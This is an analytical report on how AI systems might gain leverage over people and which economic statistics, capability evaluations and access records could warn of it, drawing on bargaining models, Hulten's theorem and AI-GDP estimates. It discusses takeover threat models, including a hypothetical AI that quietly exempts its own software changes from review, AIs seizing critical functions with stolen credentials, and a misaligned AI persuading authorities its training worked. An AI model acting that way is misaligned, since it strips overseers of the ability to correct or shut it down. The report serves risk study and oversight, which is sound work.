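# Warning signs of AI leverage: economic statistics, capability evaluations and access to critical systems

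## Two routes to AI leverage and what counts as a warning

Leverage is the ability to get others to comply because refusing would leave them worse off than complying. A landlord has leverage over a tenant with nowhere else to live, and workers who can strike have it over an employer with orders to fill. Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have begun to ask whether AI systems could gain leverage over people, and whether anyone would notice in time. They are concerned with misaligned systems, which act on goals that conflict with what their developers, their users or society intended. Misuse of AI by people is a separate problem, though it can leave similar traces.

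AI systems depend on people to make their chips, maintain the buildings that house them and generate their power. This dependence is an obvious reason to doubt that they could dictate terms to anybody.

### Leverage before self-sufficiency

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, defined a "self-sufficient AI population" in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. It is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. The systems would have to mine quartz, turn it into chips, repair the grid and find new materials when the old sources ran out. Ability alone is not enough, so an AI that could run a power plant does not count as self-sufficient while people still run the plants.

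Self-sufficiency is probably the wrong threshold for leverage, though. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep control while they still needed people for key physical tasks. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, discuss an arrangement like this, in which an AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the physical work. Lee, who expects full self-sufficiency decades later than Cotra does, thinks the arrangement would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. But Lee also thinks it would be theoretically possible a decade or more before robots could do the whole job, so even the sceptic in this debate allows for a long period in which AI needs people and might still direct them.

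Why would anyone take directions from a machine they could unplug? Bargaining theory has an answer of sorts. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models humans and AI as two parties dividing one unit of resources. Each side's leverage comes from the other side's dependence on it and from the damage it could do if talks broke down. Let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without people, γ the damage people could do to it (as a fraction of its full potential output), and *x* the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that gives no weight to human welfare will leave people better off than before only if

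*x* < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose people need 20% of the resources and can do the AI no damage. If the AI could do 70% of its work alone, it has reason to give up as much as 30% of the total, so people could get more than they need. If it could do 90% alone, it would give up at most 10%, which is less than they need. In this example, people lose their leverage before the AI becomes self-sufficient (θ = 1).

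People can also lose when θ is zero and the AI depends on them completely. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if talks failed. If failure would leave people poorer than they were before AI, an AI that bargains hard enough can leave them with only the larger of that fallback and the bare upkeep of the workers and infrastructure it relies on. That upkeep may be well below what people had before. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that the AI's bargaining power and independence grow with its capability. Most of the model's results also treat humanity as a single party. The model shows how an AI could have leverage over people while depending on them, but it does not estimate how likely this is.

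If AI can gain leverage before it becomes self-sufficient, the deadline for noticing that leverage also comes earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, calls this deadline the point of no return. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, he defines it as the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, though he says the "day" will probably be an extended period. He argues that it may arrive before world economic growth picks up.

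### The economy-share route

AI might gain leverage by doing a large part of a society's productive work, which this report calls the economy-share route. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of this route. It begins with the seldom-asked question of why economies, cultures and states serve people even as well as they do.

People keep governments and economies serving their interests partly by steering them deliberately, through votes, strikes, boycotts and purchases. The larger part of their influence is arguably implicit. Governments and economies run on human labor and thought, so they falter if they fail people too badly. This second safeguard is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it.

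In the economy, the safeguard works through wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and pay for labor about 60%. People have money because firms need their work, and firms make what people want because people have money to spend. If AI replaces that work, people have less to spend and firms have less reason to make what they want. Competition encourages the replacement, since a firm that keeps close human oversight may lose to one that drops it. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills they think AI will soon take over, which speeds up the replacement.

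States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI profits to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and can be less accountable to its citizens. Culture has had a cruder limit, in that ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities. Ideas that AI systems produce and pass among themselves would escape that check. Fixing a problem in one area can also cause harm in another. For example, a government that replaces lost wages with payments makes its citizens dependent on it just as it comes to need them less.

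None of this requires an AI system to scheme, because each step can be a sensible decision by a firm or a ministry. That makes the argument harder to dismiss, but Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe people losing leverage, and AI systems don't automatically gain what people lose. Mohseni proves that if a buyer can get the same input from several identical groups of suppliers, no group gains anything from the buyer's dependence, however great it is. The proof concerns people who supply an AI, but the logic also applies to AI systems that supply people. Ten thousand rival bookkeeping systems have no leverage over a firm that can quickly replace any one of them. They would gain leverage if they acted together and people could no longer take the work back.

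Coordinated action by AI systems may be more plausible than it sounds, because many products run on a few models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the language-model use that businesses buy through programming interfaces, and warns that failures there could affect a great many companies at once. Correlated failures fall short of coordinated pressure, but this concentration means that work which looks scattered in the statistics could depend on a handful of systems.

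Kulveit and colleagues don't expect ordinary statistics to provide a warning. In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer while their influence shrinks, and GDP looks strong. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, but by then it is presumably too late for a warning. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to measure human influence directly, by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of AI spending that nobody supervises. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation as a rough proxy for whether citizens can still follow it.

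They concede that such measures lack an outside reference point. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, raises a further difficulty. A person working with an AI may outcompete someone working alone, but with results that reflect values other than their own. A statistician would still count that job as human work.

### The chokepoint route

The other possibility is the chokepoint route, in which AI gains leverage by controlling a few functions that many others need and cannot quickly replace. This could happen even if AI controlled very little of the economy.

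Imagine forty banks that settle payments through a single network. The operator puts an AI system in charge of matching transfers, freezing suspicious ones and updating the software. The system does the job well. Over three years most of the old settlement staff leave, and nobody rehearses the manual procedure. Then an auditor finds that the system has been exempting its own software changes from review. The operator has the legal right and the technical ability to switch it off, but a replacement would take two months, and until then wages, rents and fuel deliveries would stall. So the operator leaves the system running and tolerates the exemption for the time being.

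The system in this story made no threat, and it still needs electricity, chips and a building. The network's fees might be a tiny fraction of GDP, so the national accounts would show nothing unusual at any stage. But the system became harder to refuse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that dependence on an AI-run process in finance or infrastructure can make shutdown damaging even where people keep the legal authority and physical access to do it. They also caution against inferring too much from delegation alone, since people may keep real decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. In the payment network, a manual fallback that staff could bring up by the next morning would have removed most of the leverage, which is why the word "quickly" matters so much in the definition.

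An AI system could reach such a position in more than one way. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active from passive loss of control, which it describes as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. In active loss of control, the systems undermine human control, for instance by evading oversight or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people adopt AI so broadly, and rely on it so heavily for decisions and other important functions, that they gradually lose control.

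The economy-share route roughly matches the passive kind, although a persuasive AI could campaign for a larger role. The chokepoint route can be either active or passive. An AI could seize a chokepoint with stolen credentials or work its way into one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who predicts that savvy agents will "enmesh themselves in essential functions like power grids, financial systems", making them harder to deactivate. But people can also hand over a chokepoint, as the operator of the payment network did. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes how loss of control at the scale of humanity can build up from local delegations, many of them rational for whoever makes them.

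A break-in may leave evidence in security logs, and someone has a motive to look for it, whereas a handover breaks no rules and so sets off no alarm. It leaves a contract and a few changed job descriptions. Bengio and colleagues list three features of a deployment that affect the danger in active cases: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. These features are also a fair guide to which handovers deserve attention.

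### Indicators, warnings and lead time

An indicator is something observable that should change if a given development is under way. The term has long been used in military intelligence, where an indicator may be an artifact, such as a computer file, or a behavior, such as a group buying the materials for a bomb (Kritz, 2024). A warning is an indicator reading that is early and specific enough for someone to act on.

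Cynthia Grabo, who spent three decades on strategic warning for the US government, set an even stricter standard. In *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), she holds that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that he has been warned. She recalls a discussion among intelligence officers where someone pointed out that analysts using indicators had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and China's entry into the war. A newcomer replied that they couldn't have done a very good job, because no one had believed them.

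Lead time is the interval between the first visible signal and the point of no return. For a warning to be usable, this interval must be long enough to publish the data, agree on what it shows and put a remedy in place. Suppose a statistic starts to move a year before the point of no return. If the agency needs five months to collect and publish it, officials need four more to agree that the movement is real, and a remedy takes another six to put in place, the response takes fifteen months and comes too late, even though the statistic was accurate.

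Economists sort their indicators by a similar test. Leading indicators generally turn before the economy does, coincident indicators turn with it and lagging indicators turn afterwards, as *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators* explains. These labels are relative to the business cycle, so they may not carry over to AI leverage. The share of national income that goes to workers might lag the adoption of AI by years and still lead the point of no return on the economy-share route, but on the chokepoint route it might never move. How much a reading should change anyone's mind also depends on how often it occurs when nothing is wrong, which a likelihood ratio can express.

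If the two routes work as described, they should leave different traces. The entries below are hypotheses, and some may be wrong. For example, if AI systems could seize a chokepoint only after spreading through the whole economy, that route would show up in output figures too.

| Where to look | Economy-share route | Chokepoint route |
|---|---|---|
| Output statistics | AI accounts for a large and rising share of GDP | Little or no change before the point of no return |
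| Labor statistics | Workers' share of income falls; hiring weakens across many occupations | At most, small cuts among the staff who used to run the function |
| Capability evaluations | Broad gains on ordinary paid work | Strong results in hacking, autonomous operation or persuasion |
| Security and access logs | Nothing distinctive | Unauthorized use of computers, credentials or money, if AI takes the function |
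| Contracts, permissions and fallback plans | Delegation spread over many firms and tasks | Control of one critical function, with no working fallback, if people hand it over |
| Likely pace | Years, with delays in publication on top | Possibly weeks for a seizure; years for a handover |

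## Why a small share of output can go with large leverage

The idea that an AI system could have great leverage while accounting for very little of GDP conflicts with a standard result in economics. In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that, in an efficient economy, an industry's sales are enough to calculate how much a small disturbance there will affect total output. If the same held for large disturbances, statisticians could look for AI leverage by adding up the sales of AI-run businesses, and a small total would be reassuring.

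### Hulten's theorem

Suppose an industry suddenly gets 1% less out of the same workers and materials. Hulten's theorem puts the effect on total output at 1% times the industry's sales share, or Domar weight, which is its sales divided by GDP. If the industry's sales come to 4% of GDP, total output falls by 0.04%. In symbols,

Δ log Y ≈ λ × Δ log A

where Y is total output, A is the industry's productivity and λ is its sales share.

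The formula leaves out nearly everything that seems to matter, such as whether customers have alternatives or how quickly workers can change jobs, because prices already reflect those things, at least for small changes. A factory in a competitive market buys electricity until the last kilowatt-hour is worth only what it costs. The price therefore measures what the factory would lose by giving up that last kilowatt-hour, but not what it would lose by giving up half its electricity. A household that has to save power turns off the porch light before the fridge, so each further kilowatt-hour it gives up is a bigger loss.

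Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extend the theorem to large shocks. They note that Walmart and US electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of GDP, so they are equally important under the theorem. But losing electricity would do more damage, because factories would stop, while Walmart's shoppers could drive to another store.

In EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021), Baqaee explains the difference between electricity and Walmart by how their sales shares would respond to a bad shock. Electricity's share of GDP would jump because users would pay far more for what was left, so Hulten's formula would understate the damage. Walmart's share would fall as customers left, so the formula would overstate the damage. Baqaee adds that where prices don't match marginal costs, sales shares can be misleading even for small shocks.

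Baqaee and Farhi also simulate the US economy industry by industry. Oil and gas has a similar sales share to retail trade, so small shocks to either do about the same harm. But a large negative shock to oil and gas does more harm than an equal shock to any other industry, including bigger ones. Almost every industry uses oil and gas, so consumers can't avoid the shortage by switching products. The industry also buys relatively little from other industries, which limits how much they can help restore its production by sending it more supplies. An AI-run payment network would share at least the feature of being used by almost every industry, since almost everybody needs to be paid.

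The oil crises of the 1970s are a real example. In 1972 the world spent 1.8% of its GDP on crude oil. OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, then restricted supply, revolution and war in Iran disrupted it further, and the price rose from $3.50 a barrel to a peak of $37 in 1980. By 1979 crude oil's share of world GDP was 7.6%. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that production fell 13% below its trend. With the 1972 share, Hulten's formula gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. To allow for the nonlinearity, they average the shares before and after the shock. The average share is 4.7%, which gives a loss of 0.61%, almost three times as large.

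Even a loss of 0.61% is smaller than the reputation of the oil crises would suggest. The calculation leaves out knock-on effects on employment and investment, which would make the loss larger. The 13% is also debatable, although the near-tripling doesn't depend on it. The bigger problem for using sales shares as a warning is that the correction requires oil's share *after* the shock. That share rose once producers had withheld the oil, so nobody could have found it in the 1972 accounts.

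### A worked example

A toy economy helps show how large the error could be. It produces output Y from two inputs, E and X. E could be electricity or any other function that an AI might control, and X is everything else.

Y = [0.96 X^r + 0.04 E^r]^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/s

Here s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When s is near zero, the inputs can hardly replace each other, and when it is above 1, substitution is easy. Hulten's formula becomes exact as s approaches 1. X and E both start at 1, so output is 1 and E has a sales share of 4%.

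If s is 0.1, then r is −9, and halving E raises E^r from 1 to 512. The bracket becomes 0.96 + 20.48 = 21.44, and raising that to the power −1/9 gives 0.71, so output falls by 29%. The theorem's estimate, which doesn't depend on s, is a fall of under 3%.

| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Loss by Hulten's formula | Actual loss | E's sales share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 29% | 96% |
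| 0.5 | 2.7% | 4% | 8% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 2% | 3% |

Before the shock, these three economies have identical accounts. A statistician who saw only that E had a 4% share couldn't tell which of them would lose more than a quarter of its output. Leverage depends on how much damage a refusal would do, which the sales share doesn't measure.

An elasticity of 0.1 may be reasonable for the short run. Baqaee and Farhi, drawing on earlier estimates, use 0.5 between labor and purchased inputs and 0.001 between different purchased inputs. But nobody has measured the elasticity for a payment network or a power grid under AI control, so the 29% is an illustration rather than a forecast.

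The size of the cut matters as much as the elasticity. With s at 0.1, cutting E by a tenth reduces output by only 0.7%. The cut of one half is five times as large but reduces output by about forty times as much. A small interruption that does little harm is therefore poor evidence of how much harm a large one would do.

If E doubles instead of halving, output rises by less than 0.5%. An AI system that ran a critical function very well might therefore add almost nothing to GDP, even though withdrawing it would be a disaster. Growth figures would reflect only the improvement.

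All this describes the first days of a shortage. Given time, users buy generators, revive old procedures or find another supplier, and the economy moves down the table. Workers can also move into the affected sector. In the version of Baqaee and Farhi's model where labor moves freely, halving the *productivity* of the workers who make E costs about 4% of output even when s is 0.1, because extra workers make up most of the shortfall. They consider this version better for the medium to long run, and the version where workers can't move more realistic for the short run. Oil's share of world GDP likewise returned to its pre-crisis level by 1986. OPEC's pricing had collapsed and Saudi Arabia had flooded the market, but importers had also had a decade of high prices in which to save fuel and find oil elsewhere.

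Leverage from a chokepoint lasts only as long as it takes to find a replacement, and that time can matter more than any figure in the national accounts. In the toy economy, a 29% loss lasting one day reduces the year's output by about 0.08%, which most governments would readily accept to be rid of a blackmailer. The same loss lasting two months would reduce it by nearly 5%, as much as a severe recession.

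Leverage also depends on how control of a function is divided. Baqaee and Farhi point out that industries tend to complement each other, while firms within an industry tend to be substitutes. A country can't do without electricity, but it may do quite well without one of its hundred power companies. An AI system that controlled a single utility would have far less leverage than these figures suggest, unless its copies, or other systems that would act with it, ran the rest.

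### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some emergency call lines went down. CrowdStrike's revenue in its previous financial year was about $3.1 billion, roughly 0.01% of US GDP. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly from the outage.

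CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, but nearly all were running again within a week. The $5.4 billion in losses came to about 0.02% of a year's US GDP, too little to stand out in the quarterly figures. One would expect a chokepoint with a short replacement time to give leverage over a very large number of systems, but only for days.

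Nobody used the outage to demand anything, so it is evidence about reach and only indirectly about leverage. Unlike in the worked example, the damage came from the supplier's deep access to its customers' machines. If CrowdStrike had just stopped protecting its customers, most of them could have worked normally that Friday. Sales shares are a poor guide to what happens when a supplier withdraws, and they don't measure what a supplier could do with its access.

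### Faster growth may come too late

Output statistics might still give a warning if growth sped up well before AI systems could do anything irreversible. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects something like this. In 2018 he proposed a test for a slow "takeoff", where takeoff means AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so a slow takeoff would be hard to miss.

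AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies the general form of this test to estimates of past world output, looking for times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. This apparently happened between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years after never having doubled in four thousand, and probably also between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The records for those periods are very sparse. Still, the later industrial revolution counts as a slow takeoff under this test, which gives some support to the expectation that faster growth builds up in stages.

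Even a slow takeoff might come with less warning than the definition suggests. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy where AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles in one year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from two units to four. Four years before AI output reached 100%, it was only about 1% of human output. Over those four years it adds roughly 2%, 7%, 20% and then 50% to total output, which with a little human growth makes the four-year doubling that the definition requires. This takeoff just qualifies as slow, and it would not if AI output grew faster than threefold a year. Yet the first of those four years would look like a mild boom, and statisticians might still be revising the figures for the second during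 the third.

Kokotajlo objects to using economic growth as the yardstick. He argues that the AI capabilities that will speed up the economy may differ from those that will bring about a point of no return, and that the delay before each effect may differ too. Anyone who expects the two events to happen together, or in a fixed order, therefore has to explain why. Kokotajlo doesn't claim to know the order, and concedes that growth could pick up years before the point of no return.

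One reason to expect growth to lag behind leverage is that new AI capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. To automate millions of jobs, an AI has to be cheaper than the people who do them. But Kokotajlo imagines a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run and acts as the power behind a political faction. It would be worth far more than that to the faction, yet have no noticeable effect on GDP. Growth also takes time even when the technology is ready, because firms have to design products, build factories and displace competitors whose factories are already paid for. Political and military takeovers can be quicker, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

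An AI left misaligned by its training might not need to take over anything at first, either. It might only have to persuade the authorities that the training had worked and that its critics were paranoid, as many respected people would presumably already be saying. After that, its position would improve with time.

In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, world economic growth is still near 3% at the point of no return, because new technology takes years to spread. There are many warning signs before then. Weaker AI systems make large profits, research visibly accelerates, small failures give people something to learn from, and the public is alarmed. If he is right that this could happen, people who watch only growth figures may miss warning signs that are visible elsewhere.

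### The conquest precedent

Kokotajlo supports the argument with the history of the European empires. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They also dominated the oceans and held forts and harbors along the coasts of Africa and Asia, which let them coerce kingdoms they didn't rule. World growth didn't speed up much until around 1850, so many peoples outside Europe had lost most of their ability to change the outcome long before anything unusual showed up in world output. The forts are the most suggestive part of this history, because a power that holds the harbors can put pressure on a country without running its economy.

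The precedent of European conquest rests on rough estimates of output before 1800, and on world totals that hide what was happening in the conquering countries. Britain's population, a crude stand-in for its output, grew by about 0.4% a year between 1500 and 1700, almost three times its average rate over the previous five centuries. Someone with good British statistics might have suspected by 1700 that something had changed. Spain fits the argument better. It conquered Mexico and Peru, yet its population grew by about 0.13% a year over the same two centuries, hardly faster than the 0.11% of the previous five.

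European diseases also killed a large part of the population of the Americas, which made conquest far easier and has no obvious counterpart with AI. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the analogy. The conquest shows that one group can gain lasting power over others before world growth accelerates, but we can't tell from one confounded case how likely that is.

### Objections to the timing argument

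Kokotajlo argues that AI could be somewhat useful without speeding up the whole economy. To do that, it would have to automate an unusually large fraction of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and by then it might well have automated enough of them to make at least one point of no return possible. He is responding to the objection that AI should raise growth at least somewhat before it could do anything irreversible, because there are many more ways to be useful than to seize power.

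The 30% is only his example, and the reply assumes that the dangerous tasks are no harder to automate than the rest. They could be harder, since developers train their systems for paid work and try to stop them from seizing power. But training for paid work could also produce the dangerous skills. A system that can find and fix faults in software has learned much of what it needs to break into computers, and one that can sell insurance has learned something about persuasion. People can test the order in which skills arrive, but GDP is poorly suited to that.

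Another argument for using GDP is that every proxy is imperfect, and GDP is at least concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo would rather have a measure of the right thing, even if it is vague. He accepts that the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better proxy than world output. Share prices are published daily and reflect what investors expect, so they could move years before economic growth does.

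Valuations, however, measure the profits that owners expect to keep, and dependence on AI can grow without those profits. If competition between developers drives down the price of AI services, customers could come to rely on AI completely without any rise in the developers' share prices. A system that a government built for its own use would have no share price. Valuations can also soar on enthusiasm alone. They are probably most useful on the economy-share route, as an early hint of how much work investors expect AI to do. A company's share price gives very little information about whether its systems have taken over a function that nobody can replace.

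A more practical objection to the chokepoint route is that using a chokepoint may provoke people into shutting the AI down. An AI that held up a country's payments and made demands would reveal itself as an enemy while still needing people to run its power stations. People also accept very large losses when they think the stakes justify them. Britain's output fell by about a fifth in April 2020 when it closed much of its economy to slow a virus. A government that believed it faced a hostile AI might accept a loss of 29% for some weeks while engineers rebuilt what they needed.

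This seems right for open threats from a single chokepoint with a short replacement time, and it makes the simplest version of the story unlikely. It is less convincing where replacement takes months, or where a shutdown would also disable the systems engineers need for the repair. Leverage also doesn't require a threat. The AI in the payment network never made one, and no one would use military force to reverse an exemption from software review. Each such concession would look like a sensible decision to avoid an outage, and an AI that gained a series of them could use the time to become harder to replace.

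## What output statistics would show, and when

Sales shares are a poor guide to chokepoints, but on the economy-share route, AI's leverage depends largely on how much work it does. If AI systems were taking over a society's work, their share of output would probably rise for some time before people lost their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track that share. No country includes it as a standard line in its national accounts, and economists who try to estimate it disagree about what to count.

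### Three meanings of "AI's share"

Investment is the easiest thing to count. Mint's *The AI boom is transforming the American economy beyond recognition* (2026) reports that US spending on software, data-center construction, and computer and communications equipment reached an annual rate of about $1.5 trillion by mid-2026, up from $1 trillion two years earlier. That is nearly 5% of GDP, but it includes office workers' computers and leaves out some of the generators and cooling systems that data centers need. To separate AI from ordinary computing, the research group Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending and attributes everything above it to AI. Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that this kind of estimate may become less reliable as other trends affect the baseline. Investment also mostly reflects what companies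 expect AI to do later, and people still do most of the work of building a data center.

Sales by AI producers are a closer measure of what AI does now. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. But sales measure only what customers paid. If a law firm pays $50 for AI work that would have cost $5,000 from a junior lawyer, the AI company's sales rise by $50.

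The value of the work itself is the most relevant to leverage, because it is closer to what people would lose if the AI stopped, but it is also the hardest to find in the accounts. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) uses hypothetical transactions to show how the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates GDP and employs all three authors, accounts for AI. In one example, a software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells a custom program for $100. GDP rises by $100, which the BEA records as investment in software, crediting $25 to the AI provider and $75 to the software company. If the generator also saved the company weeks of programming, the saving ends up in the company's profits, where nobody can distinguish it from gains due to good management.

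In another example, a telephone company develops its own AI customer-service program. The BEA records $50 of research and $50 of software, but no sale of AI. Free chatbots show up even less in the statistics. Brookings' *Counting AI* adds that companies usually have to record the cost of preparing data and reorganizing work around AI as a running expense, so the accounts miss much of the capacity that companies are building.

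### What a satellite account would add

The standard way to measure an activity that cuts across industries is a satellite account, a supplement to the national accounts that gathers the activity in one place. The BEA has produced these accounts for outdoor recreation, the marine economy and the digital economy, which it put at 10% of GDP in 2022.

*Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill and colleagues, 2026) describes how to estimate this contribution from the supply and use tables, which record who makes each product and who buys it. Statisticians first pick out the relevant product categories, which might be chips, software, computer services and research, and estimate how much of each belongs to AI. They can then use the tables to calculate what that part contributes to GDP, jobs and pay in each industry.

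The hard part is estimating AI's share of each category. The tables are detailed enough to distinguish three types of powered circular-saw blade, but they have no category for AI alone. The BEA would therefore have to rely on outside sources, such as chip companies' financial reports or data from market-research firms. Changing the government's own surveys would be better, but Highfill and colleagues expect that to take "many years".

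A rough version should come sooner. In June 2026 the BEA's director, Vipin Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. They are to cover the production of AI, including data-center construction, algorithm development and energy use. These statistics would be a real improvement, but a bookkeeping firm that handed all its work to AI would appear in them only as a customer of AI producers.

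Satellite accounts are also slow. The BEA published its digital-economy figure for 2022 in December 2023. Brookings proposes a faster index based on the tokens, or word fragments, that AI models process. Providers already meter tokens for billing, so they could report totals by industry and region without a survey. A surge in AI use in legal services, for example, might show up almost at once. But the index would count a token the same whether the model is writing a poem or approving a loan. It would also miss models that companies run on their own hardware unless those companies agreed to report.

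### From electricity to "AI GDP"

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, make up for the missing categories by starting with electricity, because the amount of computing done by a given mix of chips depends on the power they use. They take projections of the electricity going to AI data centers in the United States and use the power draw of each type of chip to convert them into hours of chip time. They then multiply the hours by the cost of renting that type of chip.

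| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Computing capacity, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| "AI GDP" in current dollars | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |

The spending is imputed as what the chip time would have cost to rent, whether or not anyone paid rent. The estimate therefore includes free chatbots and AI companies' own computing, which sales figures miss. But it depends heavily on the rental prices, which Korinek and McKelvey hold constant for each type of chip. A separate estimate based on chip sales broadly agrees with theirs, once they allow for its worldwide coverage.

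Spending grew by about 140% a year, which is already very fast. Adjusting for quality raises the growth rate to more than 2,000%. Statisticians make similar adjustments for computers, since a $1,000 laptop today does more than a $1,000 laptop did ten years ago.

Korinek and McKelvey measure the price of inference (running a finished model to answer requests) by tracking the lowest price of a given level of benchmark performance. The price per token fell by about 97% a year, but models also used about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer each year. The effective price therefore fell by 94%, so a dollar bought roughly 16 times as much as a year earlier. Spending also rose 2.4-fold, so inference output grew about 39-fold.

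For training, Korinek and McKelvey start from the amount of physical computing, which roughly tripled each year. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed to train a model of given quality by about two thirds a year, so training output grew almost ninefold annually. No good data exist on how companies divide their computing between the two activities, so they assume an even split, which gives combined growth of about 2,300% a year. In a shorter policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), they name algorithmic progress as the largest contributor to this growth, ahead of new data centers and better chips.

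It is unclear how much of that growth is economic value. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and usefulness is uncertain, and that people often use powerful models for trivial tasks. A firm that pays a sixteenth of the old price for answers may not need sixteen times as many. But Korinek and McKelvey argue that growth would still be extraordinary even if they had somewhat overstated the improvement.

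Their concept of AI GDP shows how much depends on the adjustment. They imagine that every data center and AI laboratory sits on an island that trades with the human economy. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it buys from that economy. In 2025 it produced $110 billion of training, which counts as investment in models, and $164 billion of AI services. It bought $12 billion of electricity and $11 billion of labor. That leaves about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. The services figure assumes that providers charge 1.5 times the cost of the computing.

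In 2023 prices, however, the island's GDP for 2025 is $31 trillion, about the size of the US economy. That is roughly what AI's output would have cost at prices from two years earlier, when nobody would have bought nearly so much of it. It does not mean that AI did as much useful work that year as everyone in the United States. The adjusted figures are better read as a measure of AI's growing capacity than of its share of the economy.

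The island's small wage bill could also mislead. The island imports its chips and data centers and counts them as investment, so the two entries cancel out in the calculation. An AI sector could therefore appear to need very little human labor while depending completely on the people who make its chips.

AI's capacity is growing fast but is hard to see in GDP, partly because prices are falling almost as fast as output is rising. The same thing happened with semiconductors, whose share of the economy stayed modest for decades while their performance rose sharply. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI's quality improvements would have added two percentage points to real GDP in 2024 and four in 2025 if all of them had passed into final goods and services. They present this as an upper bound and don't claim that the national accounts are far off today.

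They do think AI could eventually break the pattern. Better chips were useful only to the extent that people could use them, whereas AI may replace the people. Once buyers compare the price of AI with human wages instead of with last year's AI, the price may stop falling, and capacity that GDP had not shown may appear in it fairly suddenly. This would make the share a poor warning sign, because it would stay low during the years when there was most time to act.

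### How fast the share could rise

AI GDP of $250 billion is about 0.8% of a $31 trillion economy. As an illustration rather than a forecast, if AI GDP kept growing by 142% a year, as spending on AI computing did in 2025, while total GDP grew by 5% a year in current dollars, AI's share would multiply by 2.3 each year. It would pass 10% in about three years and 50% in about five.

The fifth year of this calculation makes little sense. AI GDP would rise by $12 trillion while total GDP rose by less than $2 trillion, so the rest of the economy would have to shrink by more than a third that year. It may be more natural to assume the rest of the economy grows by 5% and then add AI GDP.

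| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share if total GDP grows 5% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 4.3% | 10% | 23% | 53% |
| AI's share if the rest of the economy grows 5% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 4.2% | 9% | 19% | 35% |
| Growth of total GDP in the latter case | | 6% | 8% | 11% | 17% | 31% |

Either way, the growth would probably hit physical limits. By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, AI's electricity bill roughly doubled in 2025, and five more doublings would bring its power use to about what the United States now generates. If AI GDP grew by 50% a year instead of 142%, its share of GDP would take seven years to reach 10% and almost twelve to reach 50%.

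A publication delay also matters more when growth is faster. With growth of 142%, a satellite account published a year late would show a share of 10% when the true figure was already around 20%. With growth of 50%, the true figure would be 14%.

Nobody knows what share would give AI leverage, either, and the answer would depend on whether the systems competed or acted together.

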